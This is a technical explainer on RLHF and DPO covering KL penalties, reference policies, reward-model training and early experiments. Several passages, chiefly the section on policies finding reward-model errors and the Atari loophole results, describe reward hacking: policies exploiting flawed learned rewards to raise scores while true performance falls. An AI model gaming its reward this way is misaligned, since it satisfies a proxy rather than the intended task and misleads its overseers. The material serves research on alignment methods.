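| β | C (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | A (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL from μ |
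|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ itself | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

The ratio between two answers is often easier to work with, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(C)}=\frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(C)}\,e^{(r(A)-r(C))/\beta}.$$

Under this $\mu$, C is six times as likely as A. For A to become more likely than C under the learned policy, $e^{2/\beta}$ must exceed 6, so $\beta$ must be below about 1.12. With the same rewards and $\beta=1$, switching back to the earlier $\mu$, which gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, raises the learned policy's probability of A from 34% to 53%.

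Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant has no effect on the policy, because it cancels in the ratio. The policy does depend on the scale of the rewards, so a value of $\beta$ means little without that scale. If careless labelling halves the fitted reward gaps, for example, $\beta=1$ has the effect that $\beta=2$ would have had with the original gaps, and A's share falls from 34% to 20%.

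Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Liu and colleagues found that much smaller values worked better when a model served as its own reference. A version of Mistral 7B scored 7.6 before training, 14.0 with $\beta=0.1$ and 16.3 with $\beta=0.01$, but only 12.4 with $\beta=0.005$. Tulu 2 did best at 0.02 and broke down at 0.005, so the best value is close to values that fail. As $\beta$ fell, the probabilities of a small set of tokens changed drastically. The probability of the token that ends a response fell the most, and answers grew longer. The penalty applies to the response as a whole and doesn't prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

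The penalty also limits the harm from a wrong reward. If the labels were backwards, so that C had a reward of 2 and A a reward of 0, pure reward maximisation would give C every time. With $\beta=1$, C's share would rise from 60% to 83%, and with $\beta=5$ only to 66%. But a penalty of this kind doesn't repair the reward, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so the policy still moves in the wrong direction.

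KL divergence doesn't measure difference in meaning. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Hi there", which shares almost no tokens with "Good morning to you", a phrase with a similar meaning, but most of its tokens with "Hit there", which means something different. They add a penalty on differences between the internal representations of the policy and the reference model, and report better AlpacaEval 2 scores.

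### Answers that the reference policy never gives

If $\mu(y)=0$, then $\pi^*(y)=0$ whatever the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes this to the penalty, which becomes infinite if $\pi$ gives such an answer any probability. If $\mu$ never gave answer A, the best policy with $\beta=0.5$ would give B about 79% of the time and C the rest, however many labels favoured A.

Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. If a fourth answer had a reward of 3 and a probability of one in a million under $\mu$, the new policy would give it about once in 100,000 responses with $\beta=1$ and 18% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. In principle a small enough $\beta$ can make a rare answer common, but a learner that trains on samples from its own policy would first have to sample that answer.

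### The formula as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by the strength of the evidence and rescales the results to sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues read the formula for $\pi^*$ as an instance of this rule, with $\mu$ as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds are 6 to 1 in favour of C over A. With $\beta=1$, the evidence favours A by 7.39 to 1, so the posterior odds are 1.23 to 1 in favour of A.

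On this reading, choosing a target distribution is separate from choosing how to reach it. One can train the model, or leave $\mu$ unchanged and filter its output. With $\beta=1$, a program could keep every A that $\mu$ produces, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the Cs, and the answers it kept would follow $\pi^*$ exactly. It would throw away 71% of the samples, which is why developers prefer to train. Other targets are also possible. If the only requirement is never to give a false answer, one can delete C and rescale, which gives B 75% and A 25%.

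Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also differs from ordinary Bayesian inference, in which more data outweighs the prior. More labels only make the estimate of $r$ more accurate. If $\beta$ stays at 1, the policy would still give the false answer C 28% of the time, even after a million perfect labels.

### Does anything single out this objective?

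*Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses this to argue against the objective itself. The learner receives comparisons and no rewards, so the problem doesn't require it to maximise reward minus a penalty. Earlier theory shows that learners approach the solution of this objective, but doesn't justify choosing it. With a fixed $\beta$, the policy still depends on $\mu$ however much data arrives, and if $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the policy again collapses onto one answer.

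The paper proposes to treat alignment as learning a distribution. It assumes that an ideal policy $\pi^\circ$ exists and that people's choices reflect its probabilities:

$$P(y\text{ beats }y')=\frac{\pi^\circ(y)^c}{\pi^\circ(y)^c+\pi^\circ(y')^c},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward $c\log\pi^\circ(y)$. The paper derives three learners from it and proves that their KL error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ comparisons. The proofs require the set of candidate policies to include $\pi^\circ$ and the data to cover the answers that matter.

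In the ice example, $c=1$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, without using $\mu$. But $c=0.5$ gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 and predicts the same choices, so comparisons cannot determine which is right. The assumption therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of $\beta$ with an arbitrary choice of $c$. It also requires equally good answers to be equally probable, which seems hard to defend when their lengths are very different. The standard formula instead leaves the ratio of their probabilities as it was under $\mu$.

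The experimental gains are modest. When a 6.9-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, the variant closest to RLHF beat the human-written summary 84% of the time, compared with 82% for RLHF. The variant closest to DPO won 59% of the time, compared with 56% for DPO. Because the experiments add back the penalty on distance from $\mu$, they don't show that a learner can do without it.

### Stronger, multiple and moving references

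If $\mu$ limits the policy, a better $\mu$ might help. Liu and colleagues found that a stronger $\mu$ helped only when it was related to the model being trained. Mistral 7B scored 16.3 with itself as $\mu$, 20.3 with a stronger Mistral model, and 15.4 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was far stronger than either Mistral model. The stronger Mistral model scored 20.6 on its own, so part of the gain may have come from drawing the policy towards that model rather than from the labels.

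Developers can also use several references and penalise a weighted average of the distances from them. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact solution. The formula stays the same, but a normalised geometric mean takes the place of $\mu$:

$$\bar\mu(y)\propto\prod_i\mu_i(y)^{\alpha_i},$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1. Any single reference can therefore veto an answer. Suppose one reference splits its answers equally between A and B and never gives C, and the other is the weak policy from the table. With equal weights, $\bar\mu$ gives A 37%, B 63% and C nothing. This is welcome when the vetoed answer is false, but a reference that never gave A would veto the best answer just as completely. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence replaces the geometric mean with an ordinary average, which keeps every answer that at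 least one reference gives.

Using several references together hasn't helped much in practice. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model on two datasets with seven references. For six of the seven, DPO with that reference alone beat every method that combined them all, with one narrow exception. They conclude that the choice of reference hardly matters and that $\mu$ is mainly a check on grammatical coherence. They compare it to ridge regression, a statistical method that keeps coefficients stable by pulling them towards zero, even though zero isn't assumed to be their correct value.

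That conclusion conflicts with Liu and colleagues' findings, and the measure of success may explain why. Wu and Echarghaoui counted how often the trained model gave the preferred answer in a pair the higher probability, adjusted for length, but didn't judge the text it wrote. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Tulu 2 ranked 68% of pairs correctly at the same setting where its output broke down. The multi-reference methods that Wu and Echarghaoui tested also relied on an approximation, so their study didn't test the exact geometric mean.

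A third option is to replace $\mu$ with the current policy from time to time, one form of what *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls a dynamic reference. In theory this is equivalent to lowering $\beta$. Two full rounds with $\beta=1$ multiply $\mu$ by $e^{r}$ twice, which gives the same policy as one round with $\beta=0.5$. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference worked better than lowering $\beta$ on the equivalent schedule. It attributes this to each reset keeping the policy near answers that the reward model scored well in the previous round.

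### When the reference prefers the worse answer

DPO measures how far the policy has raised the odds of the preferred answer above their level under $\mu$. When $\mu$ favours the rejected answer, the policy can do well on this measure while still favouring that answer. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, $\mu$ makes the rejected answer 20 times as likely as the preferred one, and training has reduced that ratio to 2.7. With $\beta=1$, the training signal is then 12% of its maximum, compared with 73% without a reference.

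Even a reference that had already had preference training put the rejected answer ahead in about 45% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues treat $\mu$ as neutral on those pairs and use it as usual on the rest. In a direct comparison, this change raised the share of test pairs that the policy ordered correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. They report that their full method, which also uses a better reference and an extra margin, improved on DPO by an average of 41% on two benchmarks. In their tests on Llama 3, the change to $\mu$ accounted for roughly half of the gain.

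Whether this is a fault in DPO depends on how much one trusts the labels. With $\beta=5$ in the ice example, the optimal policy gives C 54% and A 13%, so even a policy that maximizes the objective can rank them in the wrong order. If a label is mistaken and $\mu$ gives more probability to the better option, keeping the policy close to $\mu$ is useful. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify such mistakes.

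### Doing without a reference

Some methods drop $\mu$ from the objective entirely. *SimPO* (2024) is a prominent one. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out, its reward is the average log-probability per token,

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length, and the preferred answer must lead by a fixed margin. Training then acts on the same probabilities that the model uses to write, apart from the adjustment for length. Yuan and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO in all four of their main settings, for example by 30.7 to 24.3 on AlpacaEval 2 with a Llama 3 base model. It also removes the need to run a second model during training, although *SimPO* notes that DPO could use as little memory if developers computed the reference probabilities separately.

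Deleting $\mu$ works less well. Liu and colleagues prove that using $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as the reward amounts to maximising expected reward plus $\beta$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. This is the standard objective with a uniform $\mu$, which treats every possible string as equally plausible. A uniform $\mu$ does no harm when choosing among three sensible answers, but there are $10^{94}$ strings of twenty tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, and one good answer would need a reward about $216\beta$ higher than the rest to match their combined probability. In their experiment this version scored 12.8 against 16.3 for DPO, and its answers were twice as long.

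Successful reference-free methods replace $\mu$ with other restraints, such as SimPO's correction for length or the extra training to imitate preferred answers in a method called ORPO. They also usually start from a fine-tuned model, so $\mu$ still shapes the result as the starting point. Some of their reported advantage comes from comparisons with weak baselines. ORPO scored 14.7, which was higher than an earlier DPO model trained with $\beta=0.1$ but lower than Liu and colleagues' DPO model with $\beta=0.01$.

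Some developers have also removed the KL penalty from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites two such projects, one of which used fixed rules to score answers. A policy has less opportunity to exploit a reliable rule than a reward estimated from people's choices, so success in that setting is weak evidence that developers can also drop the penalty when training on human comparisons.

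## Learning a reward first and then a policy

RLHF splits the learner $L$ into two steps. The comparisons determine a reward, and the reward and the reference policy then determine a new policy:

$$D\longmapsto\hat r,\qquad(\hat r,\mu)\longmapsto\pi.$$

Nika and colleagues write each step as an optimisation problem. Fitting the reward is maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, with the penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, and gives weights $\hat\omega$. The policy then maximises the usual reward minus penalty, added up over the steps of a trajectory:

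$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(r_{\hat\omega}(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)\Big].$$

The comparisons appear only in the first problem, learning the reward, and $\mu$ appears only in the second, learning the policy. Two datasets that produce the same reward therefore produce the same policy, even if one has a thousand times as many labels as the other.

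In the ice example, the smaller dataset leads to a more extreme policy. The 300 labels gave fitted rewards of 1.99, 0.995 and 0 for answers A, B and C. With $\beta=1$ and the original $\mu$ (0.2, 0.3 and 0.5), the best policy gives A 53% of the time, B 29% and C 18%. With the dataset of two labels, the best policy gives A 72% of the time when $\lambda=0.1$ and 95% when $\lambda=0.01$. This happens because the second step uses the fitted reward without any measure of how much evidence supports it.

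### Fitting the reward model

For text, the reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. The original layer computes a score for every possible next token. Developers replace it with one that computes a single number, which they read at the end of the response. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a pretrained model because judging text requires understanding language. Only the new layer started from random values.

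The loss for each pair is still $-\log\sigma$ of the difference between the two scores. Training usually makes one pass through the comparisons, because a large network soon starts to memorise them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each response appeared in up to eight of them, and the model overfitted in a single pass. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update prevented this overfitting and saved computation, because the model had to score each response only once.

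The labels don't determine the reward's zero point, so researchers choose one. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. Ziegler and colleagues gave the scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over responses from $\mu$. Shifting the scores doesn't change the best policy. Rescaling them makes $\beta$ comparable between experiments, but it also removes a useful effect of the original scale, on which careless labels shrink the fitted reward gaps and so keep the policy closer to $\mu$.

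### Training the policy

The second step needs no people. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a frozen copy of $\mu$ supplies the probability for the penalty. The total reward for the response is

$$R(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

A response loses reward if it has become more common than it was under $\mu$, and gains reward if it has become rarer. Suppose that, with $\beta=1$, training has raised A from 20% to 40% and lowered C from 50% to 25%. A's total reward is then $1.99-0.69=1.30$, and C's is $0+0.69=0.69$. At the best policy, all three responses have the same total reward, 1.02, so making one more common and another rarer would not improve the policy.

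The update itself is a *policy gradient*. It changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $b$ is a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt. Responses that beat the baseline become more likely and the others less likely. A baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy. A method called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. If the first four responses to the ice question are A, B, C and C, then A beats its baseline by 1.66 and B by 0.33, while each C falls short by about 1.00.

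Most of the early work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more elaborate algorithm. PPO trains another large network to predict the final reward from the text so far, which gives every token its own baseline. It also reuses each batch of responses for several updates. To keep those updates small, it gives no further credit for raising a good token's probability, or lowering a bad one's, once the ratio of the new probability to the old passes a set limit. PPO therefore uses four large networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the predictor. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the predictor and compares each response with the average for its group. *Back to Basics* (2024) found that even plain REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient with a simple baseline, beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate, and argued that a pretrained language model doesn't need PPO's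 additions. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the data matter more than the choice of algorithm.

None of these algorithms is guaranteed to reach the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested PPO on an artificial task where they could estimate the best achievable reward for a given distance from $\mu$. After two million sampled responses, the number they used in their main experiments, the policy's reward was still well below that estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap.

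### Robots and video games, 2017

Christiano and colleagues learned the reward and the policy at the same time. During training, their system sent people pairs of short clips to compare, refitted the reward to the growing set of labels, and trained the policy on the updated reward. The reward was the average of the outputs of three networks, each trained on a different resampling of the labels.

The main experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, all with a known reward that the researchers hid from the learner. They blanked out the score on the Atari screens and stopped telling the learner when a robot had fallen or a player had lost a life, because those signals reveal part of the task. Contractors were given a short description of each task and typically answered a query in three to five seconds. The researchers compared the results with ordinary reinforcement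 learning on the true reward, and with learning from synthetic labels made by a program that checked which clip had earned more reward.

On the robotics tasks, 700 human labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes a task easier to learn. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The instructions for Ant told people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

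The Atari games were harder: with 5,500 human labels, the policy learned a good deal in most of them, but often less than it would have from the true reward. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it beat the same algorithm trained on the true reward, because a policy early in training almost never passes another car by chance and the labellers gave credit for getting close. The results from human labels are less certain than those from synthetic labels, because each comes from a single run and one of the researchers labelled two of the robotics tasks.

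The researchers then taught behaviours that had no reward formula. Besides the backflip, they used 800 comparisons to train a two-legged robot to run on one leg and about 1,300 to train an Enduro car to keep level with the traffic. They supplied these labels themselves. The method was cheap enough to be practical. They estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

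They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels. In the most revealing test, they collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The reward learned from the early clips captured only part of the game, and the policy maximised that reward.

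### From games to text, 2019–2022

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Following earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, they added a penalty on distance from $\mu$. They relied on this penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so labellers judged only whether a continuation of a story was cheerful or, in a second task, vividly descriptive. For each label, a person chose the best of four continuations. With 5,000 labels per task, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 labels didn't improve these results.

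Summarisation went less well, although the numbers looked better. With 60,000 labels, people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news, and people liked the first three sentences of the text even better. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The model had learned what the labellers rewarded, and because the preference rate came from the same labellers, it couldn't show that this differed from what the researchers wanted.

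A programming mistake in the same project showed how completely the second step depends on the reward. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, and also reversed the penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered this only when it had finished.

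Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using larger models and more careful labelling. They trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement. By the end, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from these comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries.

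The 6.7-billion-parameter model succeeded partly because it wrote longer summaries than people did. Correcting for length lowered its preference rate by about five points, to roughly 65%. The researchers also couldn't show that comparisons were a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations, because they couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. Training the larger model's policy took about 320 GPU-days. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced the work with openly available models of several sizes.

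Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to general instructions. They built their InstructGPT models from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and ranked responses to 33,000. The researchers then trained the policy on another 31,000 prompts without labels. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

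The 85% figure includes the effect of the example answers. Against a model trained only on those answers, InstructGPT won 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what the comparisons added. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Training made the model worse at some standard language tests, but mixing in updates on the original pretraining text greatly reduced this loss. The researchers described the result as alignment with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

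### What the reward adds

The reward model's main advantage is that it can score responses nobody has labelled. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on two million sampled continuations using 5,000 human labels, or 400 continuations per label. Christiano and colleagues collected labels on less than 1% of their policies' experience.

A reward model can also be useful outside the task that produced it. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs only on Reddit summaries, but on news summaries it matched labellers' preferences 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). Researchers can also examine a reward model separately from any policy. The same team asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked the scores. The score rose in 83% of cases, and other people preferred the edited version in 84%. But the test also showed that the reward model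 was biased towards longer summaries. When the improvement made a summary shorter, the score rose only 63% of the time, while people preferred the edited version 76% of the time.

Reuse still has a cost, because a new reward normally means repeating the whole second step. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, look for a way around this. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, $r=\sum_i w_i r_i$, and $\pi_i$ is the best policy for $r_i$ with the same $\mu$ and $\beta$, then the formula for the best policy gives

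$$\pi(y)\propto\mu(y)\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)^{w_i}.$$

One can therefore combine the probabilities of existing policies without new training. Hamidieh and colleagues report that this often works approximately even when the new reward isn't an exact sum of the old ones.

### When the policy finds the errors

The main disadvantage is that training searches for responses with high scores, and the reward model gives some responses high scores by mistake. Suppose the reference policy $\mu$ answers the ice question with A, B and C 20%, 30% and 49% of the time, and with a fourth answer, D, 1% of the time. D is false but full of impressive terminology, and its true value is 0. No labeller has seen D, and the reward model gives it a 4. The scores for A, B and C are exactly right.

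| Policy | Share of D | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | 1% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Best policy with $\beta=1$ | 16% | 1.79 | 1.13 |
| Best policy with $\beta=0.5$ | 69% | 3.30 | 0.55 |

With $\beta=1$ the policy is better than $\mu$ despite the error. With $\beta=0.5$ it is worse, although its learned reward is more than four times as high. Testing the reward model on fresh pairs from $\mu$ would hardly have helped, since only about 2% of those pairs contain D. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern with a real reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation, higher scores eventually went with worse summaries.

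A related failure appears when researchers keep a reward and discard the policy they trained alongside it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) froze the reward models from its most successful runs on nine Atari games and used them to train new policies from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically as the real score collapsed because the new policies had found loopholes in the reward. During the original training, new labels had closed such loopholes as they appeared.

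McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the cause using a simulated running robot and synthetic labels. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy practised between rounds of labelling. With more practice, the original policy did better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward did worse. The likely reason is that a skilled policy produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons distinguish good running from slightly better running and contain little about how to get from flailing to running, which a new policy has to learn first.

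Averaging several reward models also helped in a second experiment, which used a small grid with two rooms and rewarded the policy for staying in one of them. The original policies rarely visited the other room, so the comparisons contained little information about it, and single networks sometimes assigned it high rewards by accident. New policies trained on a single network often ended up with almost no true reward. With an average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. However, training the policy longer between labels didn't cause the same trouble in the grid experiments, and McKinney and colleagues caution that the two remedies may not work on larger problems.

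They argue that a method whose reward can't train a new policy has used the reward only as an aid to learning the original policy, and hasn't really learned a reward. This matters a lot to anyone who wants to use the reward with a better algorithm or a different model, though not to someone who needs only the original policy. Language models are partly protected from this problem because a new policy usually starts from $\mu$ rather than from random behaviour, and many of the comparisons involve responses like those $\mu$ writes. A developer who pairs an old reward model with a new starting model, or sharply lowers $\beta$, loses much of that protection.

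## Learning the policy directly from the comparisons

RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons and then searches for the policy that earns the most reward. A known formula gives the best policy for any reward, and it can be inverted to calculate, from a given policy, a reward for which that policy is best. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the inverted formula to write the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, then fits those probabilities to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

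### From the formula to the loss

The best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\mu(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x),$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term looks like an obstacle, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it:

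$$P(y\text{ beats }y')=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\mu(y'\mid x)}\right).$$

The cancellation would fail for two clips that began in different states, since each state has its own $Z$.

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$ is the *implicit reward* of a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$. DPO puts it into the usual likelihood. With $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

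$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

This is the same logistic regression that RLHF uses for its reward model, with a different formula for the reward. The new formula doesn't rule out any preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as $\mu$ gives every answer some probability, subtracting a constant for each prompt puts any reward into this form, and that constant is unique. The subtraction doesn't change the comparisons or the best policy.

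The ice example confirms the algebra. With the weaker reference policy, $\beta=1$, and rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for C, B and A, the best policy gave them probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

| Answer | True reward | μ | Best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| A | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

Every implicit reward is below the true one by $\log Z$, or 0.77, so the implicit rewards of neighbouring answers differ by exactly 1, as their true rewards do. They therefore give A a 73.1% chance of beating B and an 88.1% chance of beating C. If the labels show the same proportions, no other policy has a lower loss. A has the highest implicit reward even though the policy gives B more often, because the implicit reward measures how much more common an answer has become, not how common it is.

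### What each update does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\sum_{D}\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\Big].$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term in the square brackets raises the preferred answer's probability and the second lowers the rejected answer's. The factor in front of the brackets is a weight between 0 and 1 that gives the most influence to pairs the implicit reward ranks wrongly. It is 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are equal, 0.88 when the rejected answer's is higher by 2, and 0.12 when the preferred answer's is higher by 2.

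At the start of training the policy equals $\mu$, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. Suppose that each of the three answers has its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and that the data are the two original labels, A over B and B over C. With $\beta=1$ and a step size of 1, the first label raises A's score by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5. The second raises B's by 0.5 and lowers C's by 0.5. Overall, B's score does not change, and the probabilities of A, B and C go from 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 to 0.20, 0.36 and 0.44. In each pair, the preferred answer's implicit reward is now 0.5 higher than the other's, so both weights fall to 0.38 at the next step.

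Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weight, which raised the log-probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones. On a summarisation task, the model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight, training keeps lowering it for rejected answers long after the policy ranks them correctly.

DPO takes much less memory and compute than PPO. It needs two large networks, the policy and the reference, while PPO needs four, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. Computing the reference probabilities in advance also halves the peak memory, according to *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook.

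### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first task, a version of GPT-2 had to write favourable continuations of the opening words of film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled six pairs of continuations for each of 25,000 openings. Across 22 training runs of the various methods, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from $\mu$, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly. Since the two methods have the same objective, PPO must have failed to reach the best policy, as it had in Ziegler and colleagues' artificial task.

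The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones, and chose DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. These figures are for each policy at its best sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. PPO's results also varied much more with temperature. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summary and PPO won 26%.

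When people compared the two methods' summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time if its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% if they didn't, so the wording of the instructions changed which method won.

For the third task, dialogue, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat the preferred answers in the test data. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which is far too slow for everyday use. This task had no meaningful comparison with PPO, because the PPO-trained model the researchers found online did no better than the 2.8-billion-parameter model did before any fine-tuning.

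The experiments showed that DPO could match the PPO implementations of the time with almost no tuning. They are weaker evidence that DPO would beat a carefully tuned PPO, and the sentiment results suggest that PPO had room to improve.

### When one answer wins every comparison

No finite set of rewards is the best fit to the two labels from the ice example, so DPO's training on them has no natural end and drives the probabilities of B and C towards zero.

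A large $\beta$ doesn't prevent this. Suppose that $\mu$ gives two answers equal probability and one of them wins every comparison. To bring the loss on that pair down to 0.01, the policy has to favour the winner by 2.5 to 1 if $\beta=5$ and by about $10^{20}$ to 1 if $\beta=0.1$. But for either value the loss can keep falling, and as it does the loser's probability approaches zero. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) notes that $\beta$ can slow the policy's approach to this degenerate solution but can't change which solution it approaches.

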